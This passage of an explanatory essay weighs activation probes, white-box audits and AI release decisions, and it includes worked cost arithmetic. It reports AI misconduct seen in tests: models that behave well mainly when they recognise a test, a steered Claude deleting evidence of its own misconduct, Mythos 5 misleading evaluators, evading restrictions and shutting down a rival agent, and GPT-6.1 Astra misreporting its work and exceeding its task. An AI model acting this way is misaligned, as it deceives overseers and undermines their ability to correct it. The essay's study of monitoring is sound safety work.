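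Probes suit this job because they add little computation. They reuse activations that the model already computes to write its reply, whereas a separate language model has to read the whole conversation again. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would raise the cost of running Sonnet by about 25%.

### Two systems built around a probe

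*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses.

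The researchers ran the system in a shadow deployment for a month from 1 December 2025. A shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final refusal rate was 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. Refusing every flagged exchange would have made Claude very frustrating to use, but a false alarm at the first stage requires only some extra computing.

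Most of the reduction in compute came from the probe. An earlier version screened all traffic with a small language model, which used about 77% of the system's compute. If Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers uses 100 units of compute, that version used 27.8 and would have used 6.4 without the screening model. Sending 5.5% of traffic onward instead of about 10% lowers this to 3.5, the published figure for the version with the probe.

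Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% figure as refusals of harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused and does not report how many of the refused queries were harmful.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put such probes into Gemini. In their two-stage design, the probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty around these error rates is large.

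### Comparisons at equal cost

A probe needs less computation than any language model, so a fair comparison gives each design the same computing budget. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Its probe read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and ranked conversations about as well as monitors built from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation.

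The researchers then sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to a language model and averaged the probe's and model's scores. This usually beat using the language model alone with the same amount of computing. One fine-tuned monitor with 8 billion parameters performed as well when it processed only 40% of the conversations as when it processed them all. Adding the probe did not make the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, more accurate, but the combination came close to that monitor's accuracy with much less computing.

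Their method for choosing uncertain cases would need to change in practice. They sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to the second stage, which worked because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and this rule would waste the second stage on cases that are not in doubt.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two language-model classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain dangerous information. When all three were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe stopped more harmful answers than the smaller classifier and nearly as many as the larger one, built from Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's and Haiku classifier's scores worked better than using either alone.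 It also worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's. The probe therefore complemented a reviewer that was itself a language model.

Cheaper hardware could reduce the probe's cost advantage. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) estimates that a chip designed around one small model could return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times as fast as a current GPU. Nobody has manufactured the chip yet.

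### What the flags are worth

Suppose an overseer has a million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A probe flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. That gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 false alarms, or 10,890 flags in all. Assume for now that catching a harmful conversation is worth the effort of 50 reviews, and that reviewers catch every harmful conversation the probe flags. The catches are then worth 45,000 reviews and take 10,890 to find, for a net gain equivalent to 34,110 reviews.

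Without the probe, the overseer should review nothing, because checking a random conversation costs 1 and is worth only 0.05 on average. The probe is therefore worth the full 34,110. A perfect probe would be worth 49,000, since the overseer would still have to do 1,000 reviews.

The overseer reviews about 12 flagged conversations for each harmful one caught, so the probe is worth nothing if a catch is worth less than about 12 reviews. The probe also misses 100 harmful conversations among the 989,110 it doesn't flag, or about one in 9,900. If a catch is worth more than about 9,900 reviews, the overseer should read every conversation anyway, and the probe is again worth nothing.

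In general, let N be the number of conversations, π the share that are harmful, t the share of harmful ones the probe flags and f the share of harmless ones it flags. Let c be the cost of a review, b the value of a catch, and r the share of flagged harms that reviewers catch. The net gain from reviewing every flag is

N [ π t (r b − c) − (1 − π) f c ]

If reviewers catch only a quarter of the flagged harms, the gain in the example falls from 34,110 to 360. If they catch all of them but only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, each catch takes about 112 reviews, so following the flags is not worthwhile when a catch is worth 50 reviews.

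*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does a similar calculation for a customer-service system in which an SAE feature sends suspicious draft replies to a senior employee. It assumes that 2% of drafts contain errors, that an error costs $50 if it reaches a customer, and that a needless review costs $0.42. At the best threshold, the monitor cuts the expected cost by 99.1%. That requires catching more than 99% of the errors, far more than the probes in this section catch at a low false positive rate. No employee actually reviewed any drafts for the calculation.

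### The same AUROC with very different values

The probe in the example has an AUROC of (0.90 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.945. A probe that flags 99% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones has the same AUROC, but it raises 99,900 false alarms. Reviewers would read 102 flagged conversations for each harmful one they find, so if finding one is worth 50 reviews, this second probe has no value.

AUROC averages performance over every threshold, most of which would flag far more conversations than anyone could review. It also doesn't reflect how rare harmful conversations are or what a review costs. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 on conversations unlike those in their training data. But at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. *The Calls are Coming from Inside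 the Model* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in models' calls to software tools. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters had to flag about 34% of correct calls to catch 90% of the mistakes.

The table applies these error rates to the example's million conversations. The published probes detect other things, so their rows only illustrate what such rates would mean here.

| Detector | Harmful conversations flagged | False alarms | Reviews per catch | Value at 50 per catch |
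|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 90% detected, 1% false positives | 900 | 9,990 | 12 | 34,110 |
| Same AUROC: 99% detected, 10% false positives | 990 | 99,900 | 102 | 0 |
| High-stakes probe | 430 | 9,990 | 24 | 11,080 |
| Best language-model monitor for high stakes | 550 | 9,990 | 19 | 16,960, minus running costs |
| Tool-error probe, 70-billion-parameter models | 900 | 339,660 | 378 | 0 |

The language-model monitor gains 5,880 more than the high-stakes probe, but it has to read all million conversations. It is the better choice only if reading a conversation costs less than about 0.6% of the cost of a person's review, which is just over a cent if a review costs $2.

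Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives one example in which AUROC understates an improvement in detection and another in which it overstates a probe's performance. On one set of high-stakes inputs, adding activations to a text classifier raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised detection from 38% to 64% at thresholds meant to keep false positives below 5%. In another test, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would follow malicious instructions it had just read. Its AUROC was 0.922, yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

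That second result is partly due to the AUROC comparing single attempts at a task, while the threshold had to limit false alarms over ten attempts. The same problem arises if a probe scores a conversation message by message. If it flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag 9.6% of harmless ten-message conversations. In the example, that would mean about 95,500 false alarms instead of 9,990.

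### Choosing a threshold

If catching a harmful conversation is worth 50 times the effort of a review, a conversation is worth reviewing when its chance of being harmful is above 2%. An overseer could apply this rule directly if the probe's scores were well calibrated.

Developers often train probes on a much higher share of harmful conversations than they expect in real traffic, which inflates the scores. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations gives a conversation a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is harmful. If one real conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the correct odds are 9 to 999, or a chance of just under 1%, so the overseer should not review it. The right threshold for this probe is a score of about 95%.

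A threshold can also be set from error rates, without calibrated scores. In the example, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as every extra 0.1 percentage points of false positives brings at least 2 extra points of detection. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary prompts and 5 on missed attacks. A missed attack can still count for more than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, these weights would treat one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

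Reviewers may have time to read only 5,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations. If they pick these at random, they would catch about 413 harmful ones, for a net gain of about 15,700. A higher threshold might flag 70% of harmful conversations and 0.4% of the rest. Reviewers could then read all 4,696 flagged conversations and catch 700 harmful ones, for a net gain of about 30,300.

### New kinds of conversation and updated models

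Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts that differed from the training data, including some close to a million tokens long. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash with a simple linear probe and with the probe they selected for further experiments.

| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
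| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Harmless very long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attack requests, missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attack requests over several turns, missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |

The simple probe would have looked acceptable in a test that used only short prompts. The selected probe handled very long prompts even though its training data contained none, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. To predict the number of catches and false alarms, an overseer therefore has to know what mixture of conversations to expect.

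False positive rates can also change when a developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probes or thresholds. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed these changes.

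If the false-alarm rate rose to 15.12%, the example would produce about 151,000 false alarms. Reviewers with time for 10,890 conversations would reach only about 7% of the flags. Correcting the rate takes little work, though. In the first nine tests, Shire and Kim restored the intended rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold.

A model update can shift a probe's scores, and it can also leave the probe misaligned with the signal it learned to detect. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that fine-tuning often caused this misalignment, while storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact. It recommends rechecking probes whenever training changes a model's weights.

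Developers need enough harmless examples to reset a threshold without causing too many false alarms. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless cases. More than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it only if all m scored below the top 5%, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. Gao calculates that this probability falls below 5% once m reaches 59. For a 1% false positive rate, the same formula gives 299. The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the sample. In Gao's test with the AI agent, thresholds intended to keep the false alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks.

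### What human reviewers decided

None of these studies tracked a flagged conversation through to a human decision. In the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems, the second stage is a language model. McKenzie and colleagues only suggest human review as a possible second stage. Gao states that the study did not measure the burden on reviewers or the net benefit of the alarms.

People at Anthropic use probe flags. When the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes to help its enforcement staff find and respond to cyber misuse. They said Anthropic might also block malicious traffic in real time, and that this would create friction for legitimate security research. They did not report how many conversations the probes flagged, how many of those a person read, or how often that person agreed with the flag.

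Without such figures, nobody can fill in r, the share of flagged harms that reviewers catch. In the example, r must be above 24% for the probe to have any value. Reviewers might easily exceed that, since they can read the whole conversation. But only one flag in 12 marks a real harm, and people who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss flags. The Kenyan clinicians often did not fully follow their alerts, even though most of the advice was sound.

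The formula leaves out the opposite mistake, in which reviewers take action on a harmless conversation. If they did this for 5% of the harmless conversations the probe flagged, they would penalise about 500 innocent users while catching at most 900 harmful conversations.

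## Model release decisions: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later

A release decision covers everything a model will do for its users, not just one conversation flagged by a probe. Developers also publish much more about how they make release decisions than about how they handle flags. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic searched the model's activations for signs of misalignment. It believed this was the first such audit of a leading language model, and published the results in the model's system card, a document describing the developer's tests of a new model.

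### Why good test results were in doubt

Anthropic tests for misalignment by inventing situations in which a model could gain from doing something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in these situations, but it often said that they looked like tests. According to Fortune (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research could not rule out that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

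One remedy is to count only the responses in which the model doesn't mention being tested. On one set of 100 prompts, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80% of the time, which leaves fewer than 20 responses. Even if the model misbehaved in none of 20 responses, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts, so the remaining responses could not show that the new model was better. This remedy also fails if a model can recognise a test without saying so.

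Anthropic therefore looked for signs of recognition inside the model. It trained an SAE on a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved partway through post-training, then compared feature activity in an early version and the final one. On the misalignment tests, several of the ten features that increased most represented fake or fictional content. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and older models. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the researchers sampled from

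amplified logits = new logits + α (new logits − old logits)

Setting α = 1 doubles the difference between the two models. The amplified model mentioned tests more often, and in one example it recognised a test that the normal model had not mentioned.

### The suppression experiment

These comparisons show that recognition grew during training, but not that it improved the model's behaviour. To test whether it did, the researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were SAE features, and the other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. They steered the model away from one direction at a time and repeated the tests.

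| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, but only some of the directions made it misbehave. The 8–9% misbehavior rate is the highest for any direction, and most of the others gave 0% or 1–5%. The 8–9% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

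In one scenario, company emails revealed that the model had been sharing confidential techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers steered it away from the direction associated with being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model did not discuss whether it should delete the files, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. Steering may instead have damaged its reasoning.

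Strong steering in any direction might make a model behave badly. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that strength alone does not explain the effect of the chosen SAE features, but the control does not match the four directions from paired prompts, which had different strengths. A stricter control would suppress features that are just as active in these scenarios but unrelated to tests. The researchers also adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without badly degrading the model. They could not rule out that some directions mixed recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, although the paired prompts did not refer to good or bad conduct.

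In a further check without steering, the researchers took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognition may therefore affect ordinary behaviour, but these features explain little of why the model behaves well sometimes and badly at other times.

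The researchers also steered the model during 50 longer conversations with an automated auditor. Steering along several directions made its behaviour more worrying, though never more worrying than that of Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. An overseer would respond differently to these two problems, since safeguards against misuse can help when a model follows harmful instructions but may do little when it pursues its own goals.

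### What the audit changed

The audit gave Anthropic a rough estimate of how much of the apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 came from the model recognising tests. On the 100 temptations, misbehaviour had fallen from about 11% to zero, and the most effective steering restored 8 or 9 of the 11 points. On research sabotage, it had fallen from over 40% to zero, and steering restored only a few points. Recognition could therefore account for most of the improvement on the temptations but little of it on research sabotage. Either estimate could be too low if steering left some recognition intact, or too high if steering also disturbed something else.

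The audit also reduced Anthropic's confidence in its tests. It warned that they might systematically understate the risk of harmful behaviour in real use, and called for more realistic ones. The 100 temptations also closely resembled scenarios used in training, which was another reason for caution. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar view from behaviour alone, pointing out that the model had also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

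There is no sign that the audit changed the release decision. Anthropic released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards, the third level in a system that requires stricter protections for more capable models. It justified this with tests of dangerous capabilities, which had ruled out the need for the fourth level. In the white-box section, Anthropic does not give a rate of misbehaviour under steering that would have delayed the release. It also does not explain, in that section or in its account of the safeguards decision, what it would have done without the audit.

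The audit could still have been valuable before its result was known, because the value of information averages over every result a test might give. When the researchers steered the earlier version of the model, it sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 on the 100 temptations. If the final version had done the same, Anthropic could not have argued that even at its worst under steering, it behaved no worse than a model people were already using. The audit had decision value only if Anthropic would in that case have delayed the release or trained the model further, although it could help improve later tests either way.

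### Later Claude models

Doubts about whether models recognise tests soon affected which results Anthropic published. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it withheld full results from tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. In a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was in a test and had probably recognised other tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent real situations. The model's statements were enough to raise this concern, but the Sonnet 4.5 audit had made silent recognition more plausible.

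In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cited "exploratory" interpretability work to help support its claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. It also cited evidence about test recognition and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received an unredacted version of the report and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the evidence as generally clear but in need of more analysis in places.

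Anthropic gave up much more that spring when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It did so because the model could find exploitable flaws in almost all major software, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had models of this class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Evidence of what the model could do was enough to justify withholding it, regardless of what its activations showed about its motives.

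In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely. An overseer needs to know both whether the model recognises tests and how much this affects its behaviour.

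Researchers can also measure this dependence without steering, by editing transcripts. During a hacking exercise, a model attacked real systems while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had believed this, so researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Like the edits in CHIVE, this black-box test measured behaviour directly, without anyone having to interpret a feature. It works only when researchers can make a situation look convincingly real.

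Model behaviour also led Anthropic to raise its overall assessment of risk, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. In evaluations, Mythos 5 had misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work, tried to get around restrictions in test environments, and shut down a competing agent in a shared workspace. Anthropic listed as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

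### METR's review of the August report

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

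Evidence from inside the models may therefore have contributed little to their agreement. Interpretability mostly helps show whether a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe still poses a low risk of one. This argument will weaken as models become more capable. To keep calling the risk low, a developer will then need much better evidence that its safeguards work or that its models are aligned.

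The reviewers were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If an assessment would probably return "low" even when the risk was higher, a "low" result gives an overseer little reason to change a decision. Similarly, an interpretability search that finds no features for deception is reassuring only if it would probably have found them in a deceptive model. Anthropic's researchers found no such features growing stronger during Sonnet 4.5's training, but they acknowledged that this did not rule out deception.

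Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check an interpretability result by repeating the experiment. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions. Some examples left out of the public report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The reviewers had started under earlier terms and did not have this access.

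### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in tests, the model did not always report accurately what it had done and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these two points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that press reports did not name the evaluations.

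None of these accounts mentions evidence from the model's activations. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the decline, which means OpenAI withheld the model before it could explain the problem. An explanation might help OpenAI fix the model, but it did not need one to decide against releasing it.

Anthropic's position with Sonnet 4.5 was different because the test results were good. A model may pass because it is safe or because it recognises the test, and the right decision can depend on which explanation is true. Bad results are usually less ambiguous, since a model that recognises a test has more reason to behave well than badly. But a model might attack a system only because it believes the system is simulated, and evidence of that belief could prevent a developer from withholding the model needlessly.

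### Should developers have to explain a model before deploying it?

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that knowledge of a model's mechanisms can help people decide how to use it, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy is to make that knowledge the decisive condition for deployment. They reject, as a general rule, some people's argument that AI systems are not safe to use in sensitive areas such as health care until someone can explain how they work.

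They first argue that a model can be good at one task and bad at another that looks similar, so permission should apply to a particular use. In a field experiment they cite, AI helped management consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. An explanation of how the model handles the first kind of task would not show whether it was fit for the second.

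Their other argument is that societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon doesn't need to supply a theory of how surgeons' brains make decisions. Hospitals and regulators rely on training, examinations, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues propose six similar conditions for deploying AI. The deployment must have a defined area of use, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each condition scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

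VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A single zero blocks deployment, so excellent interpretability evidence cannot make up for a lack of monitoring. A score of 1 allows an institution to consider the deployment but does not require it to approve.

Their evidence against relying on interpretability is weaker than these arguments. They cite the triage study's flawed 53-point gap and a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did. Both results concern attempts to change a model's outputs, and a tool that fails at that can still help someone decide whether to release the model. Their proposal also depends on institutions that are often missing. In one review they cite, only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

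The rule that Konrad and colleagues reject played no apparent part in the decisions on Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. Konrad and colleagues could accept this much weaker demand, since evidence about mechanisms is one of the four kinds they would consider.

The harder disagreement is over models whose good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. Konrad and colleagues say that understanding a system's mechanisms is unnecessary when others can check its outputs, but they also cite evidence that such checks can fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, not far below the 0.92 people achieved. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught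 models to game the alignment benchmarks companies report.

Konrad and colleagues respond by calling for a wider range of independent evaluators. These would catch many mistakes that one evaluator misses, but they could all be misled by a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Monitoring after release avoids much of this problem because the situations are real, but it can find a harmful behaviour only after it has occurred. That may be acceptable for a reversible harm, such as a faulty credit decision, but not for an irreversible one.

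### When tests are unreliable

The case for internal evidence is that it becomes more valuable when behaviour in tests is less trustworthy. The earlier release example shows how far this holds. It has 100 bad models in 1,000, a loss of 20 for each bad release and a loss of 1 for each good model withheld. Suppose behavioural tests, like tool A, clear 90% of good models and flag 80% of the bad models that don't recognise the tests. A share q of the bad models do recognise them and pass as often as good models do.

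The tests then clear 810 good models and 20 + 70q bad ones. Releasing every model that passes gives a total loss of

90 + 20(20 + 70q) = 490 + 1,400q

Once q is above about 29%, withholding every model loses 900, which is less than the loss from releasing the models that pass. A pass then no longer justifies release, even though most bad models may still be unable to recognise the tests.

We now add an internal check that flags 60% of bad models and 5% of good ones, and assume it works equally well on models that recognise the tests. The table gives the overseer's lowest expected total loss with and without the check.

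| Bad models that recognise the tests | Tests only | Tests and internal check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 490 | 291 | 199 |
| 30% | 900 | 459 | 441 |
| 50% | 900 | 571 | 329 |
| 100% | 900 | 845 | 55 |

The check is most valuable when the tests have just become too unreliable to justify release by themselves. The tests still catch many bad models, and the check catches enough of the others to make release worthwhile. When every bad model recognises the tests, the tests contribute nothing, and the check alone barely justifies release because it misses 40% of bad models. Distrust of tests therefore raises the value of a mediocre internal tool only up to a point, after which the overseer needs a much better tool.

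The figures of 60% and 5% are invented. The Sonnet 4.5 audit can't supply real ones, because it examined a single model whose true alignment nobody knew. The example also assumes that a bad model cannot evade the internal check. That may be false if developers use the same signals during training.

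## How to design a study of decision value

To measure figures like these instead of inventing them, a research team has to run an experiment in which only some overseers have the tool. For example, a team might want to know if labelled SAE features help auditors decide whether to release a model.

### Specify the decision

The team first defines the actions, the possible states of a model and the utility of each action in each state. Here the auditor releases or withholds the model, which is either flawed or sound. As in the earlier example, releasing a flawed model loses 20 units of utility and withholding a sound one loses 1. If the people who will use the result disagree about the loss of 20, the team can choose several values in advance and report the result for each.

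The auditors also need this information. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that an experiment can show people deciding badly only if it gave them enough information to work out the best decision. The paper examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, and only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

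The X-ray trial had a gap of this kind because nobody told the clinicians how common biased models were. The trial could measure the harm those models did, but it could not show that following their scores was unreasonable. In the audit study, the team should tell auditors what share of the models are flawed and pay them according to the losses above, because a bonus for each flaw found would give them a reason to withhold every model.

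### Calculate the most the tool could add

A team can learn a lot about a study before recruiting participants. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary experiment in which participants decide whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if they don't salt and it freezes, and 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze. The forecast chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

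The average chance is 7.96%, so someone who never looks at the forecast should never salt, and loses 7.96 points on average. An ideal participant who reads the forecast salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 points on average. The forecast is therefore worth 2.27 points. If the experiment pays $1 per decision minus a cent for each point lost, reading the forecast raises an ideal participant's expected pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents. Participants would have almost no reason to read the forecast, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that forecasts don't help.

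For the audit, the team should first estimate best-case and complementary value. Hullman, Kale and Hartline also recommend simulating an ideal decision-maker with and without the signal. If the planned number of trials is too small to distinguish the two simulated cases, the study has little chance of detecting a benefit to real auditors.

### Record credences as well as decisions

An auditor's credence is the probability they assign to a model being flawed. Auditors with and without the tool should record a credence and a decision for every model. The records from auditors without the tool give the team a baseline.

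With a loss of 20 for a bad release, an auditor should withhold any model whose chance of being flawed is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Suppose the tool's output lowers one auditor's credence that a model is flawed from 60% to 10%. The auditor should withhold the model either way, so the 50-point shift has no value for this decision. If the output lowers another auditor's credence from 6% to 4%, the shift is only 2 points, but it changes the decision from withholding the model to releasing it.

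A study that recorded only credences would make the first shift look far more important than the second. But if it recorded only decisions, it would miss the first shift, which could matter to an overseer with different stakes. If a bad release lost only 5, the cutoff would be 1 in 6, and the first shift, from 60% to 10%, would change the decision.

Credences also help explain why auditors go wrong. Suppose an auditor gives every flawed model 30% and every sound one 15%, and withholds them all because both figures are above 4.8%. From the decisions alone, the auditor seems to have learned nothing, but the credences separate the two kinds of model perfectly. Wu and colleagues divide the auditor's shortfall into two parts:

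R_V − B = (R_V − R_B) + (R_B − B)

R_V is the expected utility of an ideal decision-maker who has the signal, R_B is the expected utility of one who sees only the auditor's responses, and B is the auditor's actual average. The first bracket measures the loss from information the auditor failed to extract, and the second measures the loss from information the auditor extracted but used badly. If the team had recorded only decisions, all of this auditor's loss would appear in the first bracket, and the team might redesign a display that was already working. With credences, the loss appears in the second bracket, which suggests giving auditors feedback on their probabilities.

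The team can encourage honest credences by paying participants according to a proper scoring rule, such as squared error. It still has to ask for decisions, because people don't always act on what they believe. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even after noticing something suspicious about it. They did so even when the researchers had replaced the tool's explanations with nonsense, although more experienced participants were less inclined to.

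### Randomise access and equalise budgets

The team should assign the tool at random. Randomizing by auditor is safer than randomizing by audit, because someone who has used the tool on one model may search the next one differently, even without the tool.

Auditors without the tool need the same total time and money as those with it, and full use of black-box methods. Otherwise, as Zhong and colleagues warn, the effect of better questioning may be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. The tool's output should also count against the auditor's budget. AuditBench did not count it, but Wang and colleagues deducted two turns from their AI auditor's budget for each request to a white-box tool. The auditor then had to give up some questions to use the tool, as a real auditor with a deadline would. The two-turn deduction is arbitrary, and a team could set a better one based on the computing and staff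 time each request takes.

A third group could receive a sham tool, such as feature labels computed from a different model. This would show whether the mere presence of technical output sways auditors, as randomly shaded words swayed people in the fake-review experiment.

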